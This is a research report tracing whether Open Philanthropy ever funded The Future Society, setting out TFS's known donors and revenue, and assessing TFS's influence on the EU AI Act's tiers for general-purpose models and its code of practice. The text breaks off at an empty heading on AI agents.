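# Open Philanthropy and The Future Society: the funding record and the AI governance work

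## The two organisations and the record of grants between them

The Future Society (TFS) is a US-registered nonprofit that has worked on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) since 2014, in the United States, in Europe and in international bodies. Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker based in San Francisco and the largest funder of AI safety and governance work. It took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, but most of its grant records carry the older name. There is no known published record of a grant from Open Philanthropy to TFS, although TFS does the kind of work that Open Philanthropy often funds.

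That answer rests on records from both sides. Open Philanthropy's list of its AI governance grants from 2015 to 2020 does not include TFS. Nor does the list of organisations paid in the July 2022 to June 2023 tax return of Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Good Ventures appears in summaries of TFS's donors that run to the 2024 tax year. These records leave gaps, chiefly from 2021 to mid-2022 and after June 2023. The two funders' online grants databases could fill them, but neither has been searched completely for this report. The answer therefore means only that no evidence of a grant was found, and a later search could still overturn it.

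### The Future Society

Nicolas Miailhe co-founded TFS in 2014 and incubated it at the Harvard Kennedy School, according to the OECD's speaker biography *Nicolas Miailhe*. TFS later became an independent think tank and obtained US tax exemption in May 2017, according to InfluenceWatch's profile *The Future Society*. Nicolas Moës, an economist, is now its executive director. He previously followed European AI legislation and took part in work on drafting the EU's AI Act, according to the World Economic Forum's *Nicolas Moës*, and he represents Belgium on two technical standards committees.

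The group's mission is to "align artificial intelligence through better governance", according to *The Future Society*, its listing on the nonprofit jobs website Idealist. It develops and promotes rules for AI, from laws to voluntary standards and company policies, and convenes people who write or apply them. Its largest yearly event, the Athens Roundtable, brought 140 participants to London in December 2025, according to the group's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026).

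TFS has grown quickly. Its revenue rose from $469,326 in 2019 to $755,388 in 2021, according to InfluenceWatch, which takes the figures from Form 990, the tax return US nonprofits file each year. Kindora, a website that compiles these filings for fundraisers, lists 2024 revenue of $3.4 million and expenses of $1.9 million. Kindora's page contains at least one obvious error (a programme expense ratio of 6839%), so the filing itself is a safer source for exact numbers.

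### Open Philanthropy and the meaning of a "recommended" grant

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, and Good Ventures, which Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz started in 2011. Tuna and Moskovitz still supply most of the money, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of funders in the field. Open Philanthropy mainly served one donor before it changed its name, and it now runs 13 funds that are open to several donors, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site.

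The Bulletin estimates Open Philanthropy's public AI safety grants in 2025 at about $400 million across 226 grants. Longview Philanthropy, the next largest funder in the digest, directed about $60 million.

Open Philanthropy's staff investigate an organisation and then usually recommend that another body, which holds the money, make the grant. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* lists the main payers as the Good Ventures Foundation, the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, and donor-advised funds at two public charities, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and National Philanthropic Trust. The paying body carries out its own checks before it releases the money, but more than 99% of recommended grants have ultimately gone through.

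A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor gives money to the charity and then recommends which organisations should receive it. Because the charity makes the payment, tax filings name the charity and not the donor. A grant that Open Philanthropy recommended can therefore arrive from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and the recipient's accounts may name only the foundation, so a search for Open Philanthropy can miss it. But the foundation holds accounts for many donors, so the fact that it has paid TFS does not show that the money came from Open Philanthropy.

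General support is money that an organisation may spend on any of its work, while a restricted grant pays for a particular project. The recipient of a restricted grant must return any money it has not spent by the end date or ask for an extension.

### Where a grant would appear

Open Philanthropy's own website is the obvious place to look for grants. Each of its funds now has a separate grants database, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, so a search in one fund can miss a grant made by another. For AI safety, the Bulletin's count drew on the databases of two funds, the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and the GCR (global catastrophic risks) Opportunities Fund. The website also has an archive of the short pages that Open Philanthropy wrote about most of its individual grants from 2012 to mid-2025.

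Good Ventures keeps a second record, the *Grants Database*, which held 2,289 grants in late October 2025. Anyone can download it in full as a spreadsheet. The best search term is "Future Society", because it also matches "The Future Society, Inc." and the form in TFS's tax filings, "Future Society Inc". The search should cover the whole file, not only the organisation column, because several entries have the name of a programme in that column. For instance, the entry for a general support grant to Convergent Research has "Abundance & Growth" there. Good Ventures notes that the grants Open Philanthropy recommended also appear in Open Philanthropy's database, so the two records can be checked against each other.

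In late 2020 Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* listed every grant the organisation had made at least partly for its effect on AI governance. The 37 entries run from a 2015 grant to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, to a group of 2020 grants to think tanks and universities. Each entry gives a rough estimate of how much of the grant supported AI governance: over 90%, between 35% and 90%, or under 35%. The under-35% band includes grants only slightly connected with governance, such as those to the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. Because the list is so broad, TFS's absence from it is good evidence that Open Philanthropy had made no grant for TFS's AI work by the end of 2020.

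Good Ventures Foundation's tax return provides another check, because private foundations must itemise what they pay out. Its *Form 990-PF* for July 2022 to June 2023, a year in which it paid about $321 million in grants, does not list TFS. The recipients are in alphabetical order, and TFS is absent both under F, where the list goes from the Foundation for Food & Agriculture Research to Futurewise, and under "The", where it goes from Stanford University's board of trustees to the Good Food Institute. The return includes small payments, such as a $1,500 prize to an individual, but leaves out anything paid from the donor-advised funds.

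Sources on TFS's donors also show no grant from Open Philanthropy. In October 2023, InfluenceWatch used TFS's tax returns, its EU lobbying disclosures and other funders' websites to name five donors, none of them Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures. Kindora's list, which runs a year or more later, includes neither. Here again, a donor-advised fund would hide Open Philanthropy's name in these documents. Open Philanthropy asks grantees that lobby when and where they will have to disclose the funding entity, but that entity may be the charity that holds the account.

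### What a missing entry proves

Karnofsky (2016), in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, called sharing what Open Philanthropy learns one of the organisation's core values. Under its current policy, its databases contain the "vast majority" of grants. It omits grants in what it calls rare cases, where publication could endanger a grantee's safety or privacy or make its work much less effective, particularly in sensitive political or legal environments. Its guidance for grantees describes adding basic information about all grants as the default, but the policy's narrower statement is safer to rely on. The Bulletin's estimate for 2025 also counts only public grants, and the total of the others is unknown.

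TFS does political work, and some of its projects touch on contested legislation, but work on AI policy is evidently not enough on its own to bring a grant under the exception and keep it off the website. Open Philanthropy has published many grants to groups that do similar work, including $3,000,000 to the Center for Responsible Innovation, which promotes AI-related issues and develops policy.

Delay is a more ordinary explanation for a gap. Open Philanthropy typically publishes an entry within a few months of making the grant, and sometimes waits for the grantee's own announcement. In late October 2025, the entries at the top of the Good Ventures database had award dates of May 2025. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* describes an earlier procedure under which pages could also wait in a backlog, and a single page could cover several similar grants. Open Philanthropy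 says only that it "may" publish contracts, so it could also have bought research from TFS without publishing an entry.

A missing entry is thus strong evidence against an ordinary grant more than a year old, but weak evidence about grants made in the last few months, contracts, or money that reached TFS through somebody else.

### How a search can mislead

The record lists each grant under its legal recipient, which may not be the group that does the work. In the 2022–23 tax return, $1,960,000 for the research group Epoch appears under Rethink Priorities, and $100,000 for a database of AI incidents appears under the Players Philanthropy Fund. An Open Philanthropy page of recent grants lists $35,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for research at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Such arrangements often help groups that lack charitable status of their own. TFS has had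 that status since 2017, and Open Philanthropy typically checks only that a US charity has it, so TFS would have had little need of a host. A quick search of the purpose column for "Future Society" would still be worthwhile.

Money is harder to trace through intermediaries that choose their own grantees. Open Philanthropy has supported several such funds, including the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. It also made four grants to the Future of Life Institute between 2015 and 2018, and that institute has made grants to TFS. No record connects the two sets of payments. Even if some of the money was the same, the decision to fund TFS would have been the institute's.

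Conversely, Open Philanthropy could help arrange a grant that another donor pays for. In a call for proposals on AI risk, Open Philanthropy told applicants that the money might come from Good Ventures or from any of more than 20 other philanthropists. Such a grant would not necessarily appear in Good Ventures' database or tax returns.

Similar names are the most likely cause of a false positive in a search for grants to TFS. The Future of Life Institute is a separate body with its own staff and donors. The World Future Society, an association of futurists, is also separate. Open Philanthropy's *Future Forum Foundation — Future Forum* records a grant of $654,500 to the Future Forum Foundation for a conference that brought together communities interested in emerging technology. A search for "future" would return this grant, but none of the money went to TFS.

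### The AI governance grants that Open Philanthropy did make

Open Philanthropy has supported AI governance work outside the United States, so TFS's absence does not reflect a general refusal to do so. The nearest comparison is probably the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a London policy organisation. In November 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended $636,000 over two years for the institute's papers, roundtables and policy briefings, according to Good Ventures' *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change — AI Governance Initiatives*. TFS produces much the same things. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank, received $1,461,194 in general support over two years, according to an entry listed alongside Open Philanthropy's *University of Michigan — Scalable Oversight Research*.

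These sums are large relative to TFS's earlier budgets. The Simon Institute's grant comes to about $730,000 a year, slightly less than TFS's entire revenue in 2021. A direct grant to TFS on that scale would be difficult to overlook in its accounts from that time.

Other grants went to research centres. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, received $2,800,000 in June 2025, according to Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)*, and the Governance of AI Lab at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem received $2,725,000 two months earlier. The 2022–23 tax return lists smaller European payments, including $100,961 to Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank, for research on the semiconductor industry and the movement of skilled workers, and $23,245 to the University of Pavia in Italy for a course on ethics, law and AI. It also lists $769,680 for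 AI policy work by Longview Philanthropy, paid through the Effective Ventures Foundation USA.

Open Philanthropy explained its thinking about such grants most fully in the 2020 review. It wanted to improve the outcome of "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but it was hard to know which nearer goals would help. One of its examples was tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, which might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or might increase it by giving an advantage to AI development in countries with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. Open Philanthropy used the term "sign uncertainty" for this doubt about whether success would do good or harm, which adds to the usual doubt about whether a project will succeed.

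The review illustrates why this matters to a funder with the example of a $1 million grant that has a 60% chance of no effect and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. Now suppose the chance of benefit stays at 40%, but there is also a 20% chance of 100 units of harm. Benefit is still twice as likely as harm, but the expected value falls to 40 − 20 = 20 units, or one unit for every $50,000. Open Philanthropy wrote that this effect was often sufficient reason to set a goal aside.

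It therefore favoured research into which goals were worth pursuing, training and career support for people entering the field, and advice to governments and companies. It also backed advocacy for a few aims it had come to think beneficial, such as better methods to ensure that advanced AI systems behave as intended. The review predates the European Commission's proposal of the AI Act in April 2021, and Open Philanthropy later funded policy organisations despite its doubts. The review does not mention TFS, and no available source gives this reasoning as an explanation for the missing grant. No public document shows whether TFS ever applied for one.

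## Who has paid for The Future Society's work

TFS depends mainly on private donors. The best documented give through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant rounds for a small group of philanthropists, chiefly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. SFF recommended about $1.09 million in grants to TFS between 2020 and 2025.

The 2026 round included a new funder, Dustin Moskovitz, who is the source of $277,000 for TFS. He and Cari Tuna supply most of Open Philanthropy's money. SFF does not say how he pays the $277,000 or whether Open Philanthropy had any part, so this is not a documented Open Philanthropy grant, but it is the closest known link between the two organisations.

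Other donors gave more in a single year but are harder to identify. Two organizations whose own backers remain unknown provided about half of TFS's funding in 2023.

### Grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund

SFF's list of grants includes TFS in seven rounds:

| Round | Source of the money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, first half | Jaan Tallinn | $130,000 | General support |
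| 2020, first half | Jed McCaleb | $30,000 | General support |
| 2020, second half | SFF's donor-advised fund | $37,000 | General support |
| 2022, second half | Jaan Tallinn | $84,000 | General support |
| 2023, second half | Future of Life Institute | $365,000 | General support |
| 2023, second half | Jaan Tallinn | $11,000 | General support |
| 2024 | Jaan Tallinn | $97,000 | General support |
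| 2025 | Jaan Tallinn | $336,000 | General support |
| 2026 | Jaan Tallinn | $42,000, plus a matching pledge of $150,000 | General support |
| 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz | $277,000 | General support |

The total without the matching pledge is $1,409,000, and $700,000 of that came from Tallinn under his own name. The $37,000 from SFF's own account may also have originally been his money, because SFF began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that Tallinn had funded.

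These figures are recommendations, and a few of the grants may never be paid. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), Tallinn might not complete a grant that proves logistically difficult.

SFF calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Several evaluators, called recommenders, each estimate how much good each applicant would do with additional money. As the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) described it, an algorithm then gives the recommenders turns at allocating money according to those estimates. They discuss the results and revise their estimates until the last meeting. The donors decide how much to defer to each recommender and can adjust the final amounts.

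This method favours applicants that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone mildly likes. For example, all $336,000 of TFS's 2025 grant, its largest from Tallinn, came from the Freedom Track, a panel made up of Nell Watson, Zvi Mowshowitz and one anonymous member. The six recommenders on the Main Track and the three on the Fairness Track allocated TFS nothing. They did not necessarily oppose the grant, since an applicant needs less money once another panel has funded it. But the grant depended on very few people, in a year when their panel recommended about $14 million instead of the expected $2 million to $4 million.

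The matching pledge in the 2026 round depends on TFS raising money elsewhere. SFF introduced these pledges in 2025, at rates such as $0.50, $1 or $3 for each outside dollar. The rate for TFS is not public. To collect the full $150,000, TFS would have to raise $300,000 at the lowest of those rates but only $50,000 at the highest.

### One grant in three records

The $365,000 from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) is easy to count twice. FLI took part in SFF's 2023 round as a donor alongside Tallinn, so the grant appears in SFF's list. It also appears on FLI's own grant page, dated 6 December 2023, with the same amount and purpose. Adding the two entries together would credit TFS with $730,000, double the recommended amount. TFS then declared a contribution of 365,000 from FLI in its EU lobbying disclosure, which is almost certainly the same money.

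The problem affects other organisations too. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Grants* lists general support for AI Impacts, the Oxford China Policy Lab and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and FLI donated to all three in the same SFF round.

FLI and Tallinn are also not fully independent sources of funding. Tallinn gave FLI $347,000 through SFF in the second half of 2020. That does not mean FLI's later grant was his money, but both donors belong to the same small group of funders.

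### Moskovitz's 2026 grant

Moskovitz is not listed as a source in any earlier SFF round. In 2026 he is listed with Tallinn as a source for most of the main round's grants, so TFS was not a special case. The round was also unusually large. SFF expects it to distribute $63.64 million, more than twice the upper end of its original estimate.

Moskovitz has made a similar commitment to *Lightcone Commons*, a new grant programme that also uses the S-Process and tentatively listed about $5 million from him for its first round in 2026. Donors in that programme split the funding when their preferences overlap, according to *Introducing Lightcone Commons*. If SFF's 2026 round worked the same way, the amounts beside each name may partly reflect how the two men divided the cost, rather than how much each valued TFS.

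The main difference from an Open Philanthropy grant is that SFF's recommenders, not Open Philanthropy's staff, assess the recipient. Moskovitz could have asked the staff for advice, but there is no public evidence that he did.

The grant will appear in Good Ventures' records if he pays through Good Ventures, or under the name of the charity that holds the fund if he uses a donor-advised fund. If he pays personally, SFF's list might remain the only public record.

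### The donors TFS declared for 2023

Organisations that seek to influence EU policy declare their finances in the EU Transparency Register. LobbyFacts, a website that republishes the register's data, has TFS's entry as it stood in September 2024. It covers the 2023 financial year and gives a total budget of €1,990,992:

| Contributor | Declared amount | Share of declared budget |
|---|---|---|
| DALHAP Investments Limited | €750,000 | 37.7% |
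| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | €377,000 | 18.9% |
| Future of Life Institute | €365,000 | 18.3% |
| Laidir Foundation | €274,000 | 13.8% |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | €155,000 | 7.8% |
| Not named | €69,992 | 3.5% |

The five named contributions add up to €1,921,000. The list does not have to be complete, because the 2021 agreement between the EU institutions that governs the register requires a non-commercial organisation to name only contributors that gave more than €10,000 and more than 10% of its annual budget. For TFS the threshold was about €199,000, but it also named the McGovern Foundation, which gave less.

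The amounts are probably in dollars, despite the euro signs. FLI recommended $365,000, and TFS declared €365,000, which would have been worth roughly $395,000 at 2023 exchange rates. But the total seems to be in euros, because it is about 8% lower than the $2,173,381 of revenue TFS reported to the US tax authorities for the same year, which is close to the difference in value between the two currencies.

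If TFS converted the total but not the individual contributions, the unnamed remainder is $252,381 ($2,173,381 − $1,921,000), or 11.6% of revenue rather than 3.5%. The larger figure would fit TFS's statement that sponsors of its yearly Athens Roundtable together provide about 10% to 12.5% of its revenue. If the remainder were only 3.5%, some of the five named contributors would have to be sponsors too. This explanation is an inference, and TFS could settle it by publishing its 2023 contributions in a single currency.

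DALHAP Investments and the Laidir Foundation together provided about half of the year's budget (51% taking the amounts at face value, or 47% if they are in dollars). The register requires contributors' names, but a company or foundation can comply without revealing whose wealth it holds. No reliable source found so far identifies the people behind either body, and their names alone are not enough to link them to Open Philanthropy or any other funder.

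A search found no copy of TFS's entry for the 2024 or 2025 financial years. Those entries would show whether DALHAP and Laidir kept giving and who paid for TFS's growth in 2024.

### The Silicon Valley Community Foundation payment

The Silicon Valley Community Foundation's payment to The Future Society matters because Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) have both recommended grants through donor-advised funds there. SFF keeps its account under its own name and occasionally uses donor-advised funds elsewhere.

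Publicly listed SFF grants can account for only part of the 2023 payment. Tallinn's recommended grants to TFS from the second half of 2022 and the second half of 2023 total $95,000. Even if the foundation paid both in 2023, they would make up only about a quarter of the declared 377,000. The rest must have come from another account holder, the foundation's own funds or an unlisted SFF grant.

Another possibility is that the foundation handled both FLI's and Tallinn's parts of the SFF recommendation for TFS in late 2023. Together they came to $376,000, almost exactly the amount that TFS attributed to the foundation. But TFS declared FLI's contribution separately, so in that case it would have counted $365,000 twice in its disclosure. The match could easily be a coincidence.

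No available filing shows which donor the payment came from, and the foundation's own tax return would not show this either. Open Philanthropy's grants database is a better place to check because it should by now include almost any grant Open Philanthropy recommended in 2023. If a complete search finds nothing, Open Philanthropy is unlikely to be the source, though the donor would still be unknown.

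### Income and spending

TFS's revenue nearly tripled between 2021 and 2023, from $755,388 to $2,173,381, and then rose by a further 57% to $3,406,697 in 2024.

Spending has not kept pace with revenue. TFS spent $1,927,009 in 2024 and had a surplus of $1,479,688, enough to cover about nine months of work at that year's rate. US nonprofits often record the whole of a multi-year grant in the year the donor commits it, so some of the 2024 revenue may already be assigned to work in 2025 or later.

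SFF's 2023 recommendations for TFS, including FLI's share, equaled about 17% of TFS's revenue that year. Its 2024 recommendation equaled less than 3% of that year's revenue. Payments may arrive in a later year than the round they belong to, but even the 2023 and 2024 recommendations together would cover only about 14% of TFS's 2024 revenue. Most of the growth in revenue therefore came from donors outside SFF.

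Sponsorship is a smaller source of funding. TFS's sponsors have included foundations, law firms, companies, intergovernmental organisations and other nonprofits. Each package is worth about 1% of TFS's budget, or roughly €20,000 in 2023, so no single sponsor at that level has much financial influence over TFS. Contracts for services also seem to have been minor, since TFS declared donations and grants as its major types of funding for 2023. The exact figure would be on its Form 990, which lists contract income separately from contributions.

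### Funding and independence

There is no known published criticism of TFS's funding in particular. But its records give reason to ask, as critics often do of policy groups, whether a few donors have too much influence and whether the public can find out who those donors are.

DALHAP provided more than a third of the money in TFS's 2023 accounts, and losing it would have forced TFS to find a replacement or make large cuts. Some known donors also have firm views on AI policy. FLI campaigns on the subject. Tallinn's priorities include liability laws, off-switches and speed limits for AI, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, and TFS declared an interest in the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, among other files.

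That overlap does not show that Tallinn directed TFS's work. Donors tend to choose organisations that already agree with them, and SFF's recommenders may support applicants outside his priorities. Every SFF grant to TFS was for general support rather than a particular project. In its register entry, TFS stated that it does "not represent interests of any entity other than The Future Society". This is TFS's own description, but nothing in the grant records contradicts it.

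DALHAP, Laidir and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation together supplied between 64% and 70% of TFS's money in 2023, depending on which currency the declared amounts are in. TFS disclosed all three names and the amounts, but an outsider cannot tell who originally gave most of the money, or what interest those people might have in the laws that TFS works on.

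## The Future Society's work on the EU AI Act and its code of practice

TFS asked for several things that the EU's AI Act now contains, including stricter duties for the most powerful AI models and a European AI Office to supervise them. Governments, members of the European Parliament and other nonprofits wanted the same things, so the law would probably have included them without TFS. TFS asked for more than it got on the size of model at which the strictest duties begin, which is the easiest detail to trace. No known account by a negotiator or outside researcher credits TFS with any part of the text.

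### How the Act came to cover general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 as essentially a product safety law. Such laws suit products with a single purpose, according to Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act*, but people can use a large language model for almost anything. The law firm CMS notes in *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* that the proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position with duties for "foundation models", its term for roughly the same models. Parliament, the member states and the Commission reached a political agreement in December 2023. The Act now sets transparency duties for all general-purpose models and adds safety duties for those with "systemic risk", which could cause harm across the whole EU market or society.

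The code of practice is a voluntary document that explains how companies can meet these duties. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, and the Commission received the final version in July 2025, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, has had the power to enforce them for new models since August 2026 and will gain it for older models in August 2027. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus for AI, clarified the Office's powers when it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

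### What TFS proposed

TFS responded to the Commission's proposal in 2021 with a paper, *Trust in Excellence & Excellence in Trust*. The reading notes *FutureSociety2021TrustInExcellence* quote its main recommendations. TFS welcomed the Commission's plans for a European AI Board and for regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings where companies can test AI products before selling them. It wanted the EU to back these plans with a "strong & effective governance capacity". It also wanted most of the regulatory burden to fall on the companies that know most about a system, to keep poor products from filling the market when buyers cannot judge quality.

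In the same paper, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, TFS criticised the Act's focus on the intended purpose of each AI system. Its main complaint was that the Act would miss AI's wider effects on society. In the quoted passages, TFS did not yet ask for separate rules for general-purpose models.

It had a full scheme for such models by 27 September 2023, when it published The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023). The scheme separated models from the generative AI systems that companies build on top of them, and it had three levels:

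- Generative AI systems, with more than 400 providers, would face the fewest requirements.
- "Type-I" general-purpose models, with about 14 providers, would face more.
- "Type-II" models, the most advanced, with about ten providers, would have to meet the full list.

TFS wanted regulators to sort models by how general their capabilities were, which it considered a fairly good predictor of risk. Until someone found a better measure, regulators could estimate generality from the amount of computation used in training. Developers can predict this amount because computation is one of their main costs. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and the largest models of 2023 took more than 10^25 FLOPs to train.

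In December 2023, shortly before the final negotiations, The Future Society (TFS) published its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which estimated what strict rules would cost. It used Parliament's draft Article 28b, the most demanding version then under discussion. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, TFS estimated €362,500 for internal evaluations, €101,162 for external ones and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total, about €824,000, is 1.34% of the investment in such a model, and the share falls to 0.07% for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. TFS concluded that the EU could impose stricter binding duties than negotiators were then considering, starting at 10^24 FLOP, without hindering innovation.

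TFS deliberately set the compliance costs in this estimate high, assuming San Francisco salaries and five extra staff for three months. But it also assumed a high total investment, which makes compliance a smaller share of the total. Every developer in the calculation buys its own chips and spends about €41 million a year on staff, a figure TFS derived from OpenAI's 2022 accounts. At 10^24 FLOP, that payroll is about two-thirds of the investment. If a smaller developer spent a tenth as much on staff, compliance would take about 3.4% of its investment, two and a half times TFS's figure. That share is still modest, but it would fall on the companies least able to pay. TFS called its calculations "back-of-the-envelope".

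TFS also proposed a European AI Office and a "dialogue mechanism" between developers and authorities, according to a summary of its 2023 tax return in the nonprofit database Cause IQ. In the EU Transparency Register, it declared further memos on sandboxes and on Europe's capacity to test AI systems against common benchmarks.

### Access to the Commission

LobbyFacts lists seven high-level Commission meetings with TFS. Two of these are almost certainly the same discussion of strategic foresight, because they have the same date in August 2022 and the same official. The other five concerned the AI Act:

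| Date | Commissioner's cabinet | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October 2023 | Věra Jourová | AI Act |
| 23 November 2023 | Thierry Breton | AI Act |
| 30 November 2023 | Věra Jourová | AI Act |
| 11 March 2024 | Margrethe Vestager | Implementation and the set-up of the AI Office |
| 27 June 2024 | Margrethe Vestager | Governance and implementation |

A cabinet is a commissioner's personal team of advisers. One adviser, Werner Stengg, attended four of the five meetings, and Maurits-Jan Prinz attended the one with Breton's cabinet. The October meeting was nine days after TFS published its three-level scheme, and the two November meetings were within three weeks of the political agreement.

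TFS had good access for a small group. It declared four people working part-time on EU policy, equal to two full-time lobbyists, including time spent on research. None of them had a pass to the European Parliament.

The list leaves out meetings with lower-level Commission staff, members of Parliament and national governments. That is a serious gap, because Parliament and the governments had to agree on the law, while the Commission largely acted as a broker in the final talks. The list also stops in September 2024. The live register would show any later meetings, including those held while experts were drafting the code.

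Access may have become harder to get since then. NGOs had 16% of meetings with commissioners' cabinets in 2025, down from 22% during the previous Commission, according to The Good Lobby's *Who gets access to the EU Commission* (2026). Companies and trade associations together had 69%.

### Testing one proposal: the tiers for general-purpose models

A law can resemble a group's proposal even if the group had no effect on it. A fair test of influence has to establish what the group asked for and when, who else wanted it, whether the group could reach the people who decided, how closely the final text matches the proposal, and whether anyone involved credits the group. The tiers are the best proposal to test because TFS published its detailed version before the deal.

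TFS proposed its scheme in September 2023, about three months after Parliament adopted Article 28b and about ten weeks before the agreement. Parliament's text had extra duties for generative AI, but its basic duties applied to every foundation model, however powerful. TFS's stricter level for the most advanced models was therefore a real change from Parliament's position.

Others were proposing it too. On 1 December 2023, Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, published a two-tier plan that it described as "in line with Spain", which was then leading the negotiations for the member states. According to the news summary *EU AI legislation*, the Commission proposed its own tiered compromise, with codes of practice for models with systemic risk. Another nonprofit, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, made four proposals on the most advanced models in its *RCG Position Paper*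 (Bas, 2023).

In October 2023, Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* urged negotiators to reject a planned tier for "general purpose systems at scale". Such a tier was thus under discussion within about a month of TFS's paper. TFS may have contributed to that discussion or been responding to it.

The meetings gave TFS an opportunity to make its case at the right time, but the public entries give only the subject and not what anyone said. The final text is more informative:

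| | TFS's proposals in 2023 | The AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI systems | Fewest requirements | Transparency duties (Article 50) |
| General-purpose models | Some of the requirements | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data (Article 53) |
| Most advanced models | All of the requirements | Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity (Article 55) |
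| How regulators identify the most advanced models | Generality of capabilities, estimated from training computation | "High-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes above a set amount of training computation (Article 51) |
| Where strict duties begin | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |

The structure is very similar, but the threshold is ten times higher than the one TFS wanted. By TFS's count in December 2023, ten models had passed 10^24 FLOP and two had passed 10^25, so the Act's strictest duties would have covered a fifth of the models TFS wanted them to cover. Unlike Article 28b, Articles 53 and 55 also don't require providers to involve independent experts in evaluations or set up a quality management system. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the threshold is under review, so it may still change.

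A brief search of research papers found no study that attributes the tiers to TFS. On present evidence, TFS was one of several groups that argued for tiers, and it may have helped keep them in the text when some negotiators preferred self-regulation. But the Act would probably have had tiers anyway, because Spain and the Commission both took part in the negotiations and backed them. Negotiators' accounts would be better evidence, and searching them could change this assessment.

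### The AI Office and the other proposals

The case that TFS had influence is weaker for the AI Office. PYMNTS's *MEPs push for new office to enforce the EU’s AI rulebook* reports that members of Parliament themselves proposed such an office, which could issue opinions and would have to consult businesses and civil society twice a year. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, backed Parliament's plan in *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023). TFS's tax return shows that it recommended an office during 2023, but not whether it did so before Parliament proposed one.

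The Commission created the Office by a separate decision that took effect on 21 February 2024, according to Baker McKenzie. TFS discussed the Office's set-up with Vestager's cabinet three weeks later. That meeting could still have affected how the Office would work, but not the decision to create it.

The Act also has something close to TFS's dialogue mechanism. Under Articles 91 and 92, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with a company before demanding information or access to a model. TFS's description in the tax return is brief and too general for a close comparison. The Office's tasks also include developing benchmarks for general-purpose models, a subject TFS had written about. Sandboxes were in the Commission's original proposal, so TFS could have influenced only their details.

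TFS supported the Act despite the higher threshold. In *TFS supports the approval of the EU AI Act* (2024), it called the Act a "difficult but successful compromise" and warned that a replacement law would take at least two more years.

### The code of practice

TFS took part in the debate over the code but does not appear to have written any of it. It listed the code's consultation, working groups and plenary meetings among its main EU targets in 2024, and published an opinion article on the code that autumn. After the third draft appeared in March 2025, TFS published five recommendations in *Closing the Gap*. Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald drafted the safety chapter as chairs, with six vice-chairs, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

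Many organisations had a similar role. The nonprofit Partnership on AI joined the plenaries and all four working groups and commented on several drafts, according to its *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice*. Participants could comment during meetings or in writing within two weeks. The European Commission also invited companies that make general-purpose models to separate workshops with the chairs.

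In CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), a group of civil society organizations objected that the third draft of the code had moved risks to fundamental rights and risks from child sexual abuse material into an appendix of voluntary measures. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human rights group WITNESS found the final version more balanced, but still thought the drafters had put private interests ahead of civil society's requests.

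Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said that lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that model providers had "obtained important concessions", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

None of these assessments isolates TFS's contribution. The most direct test would be to compare TFS's five recommendations with the third draft and the final safety chapter, then check whether other participants had asked for the same changes.

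### AI agents and the work on implementation

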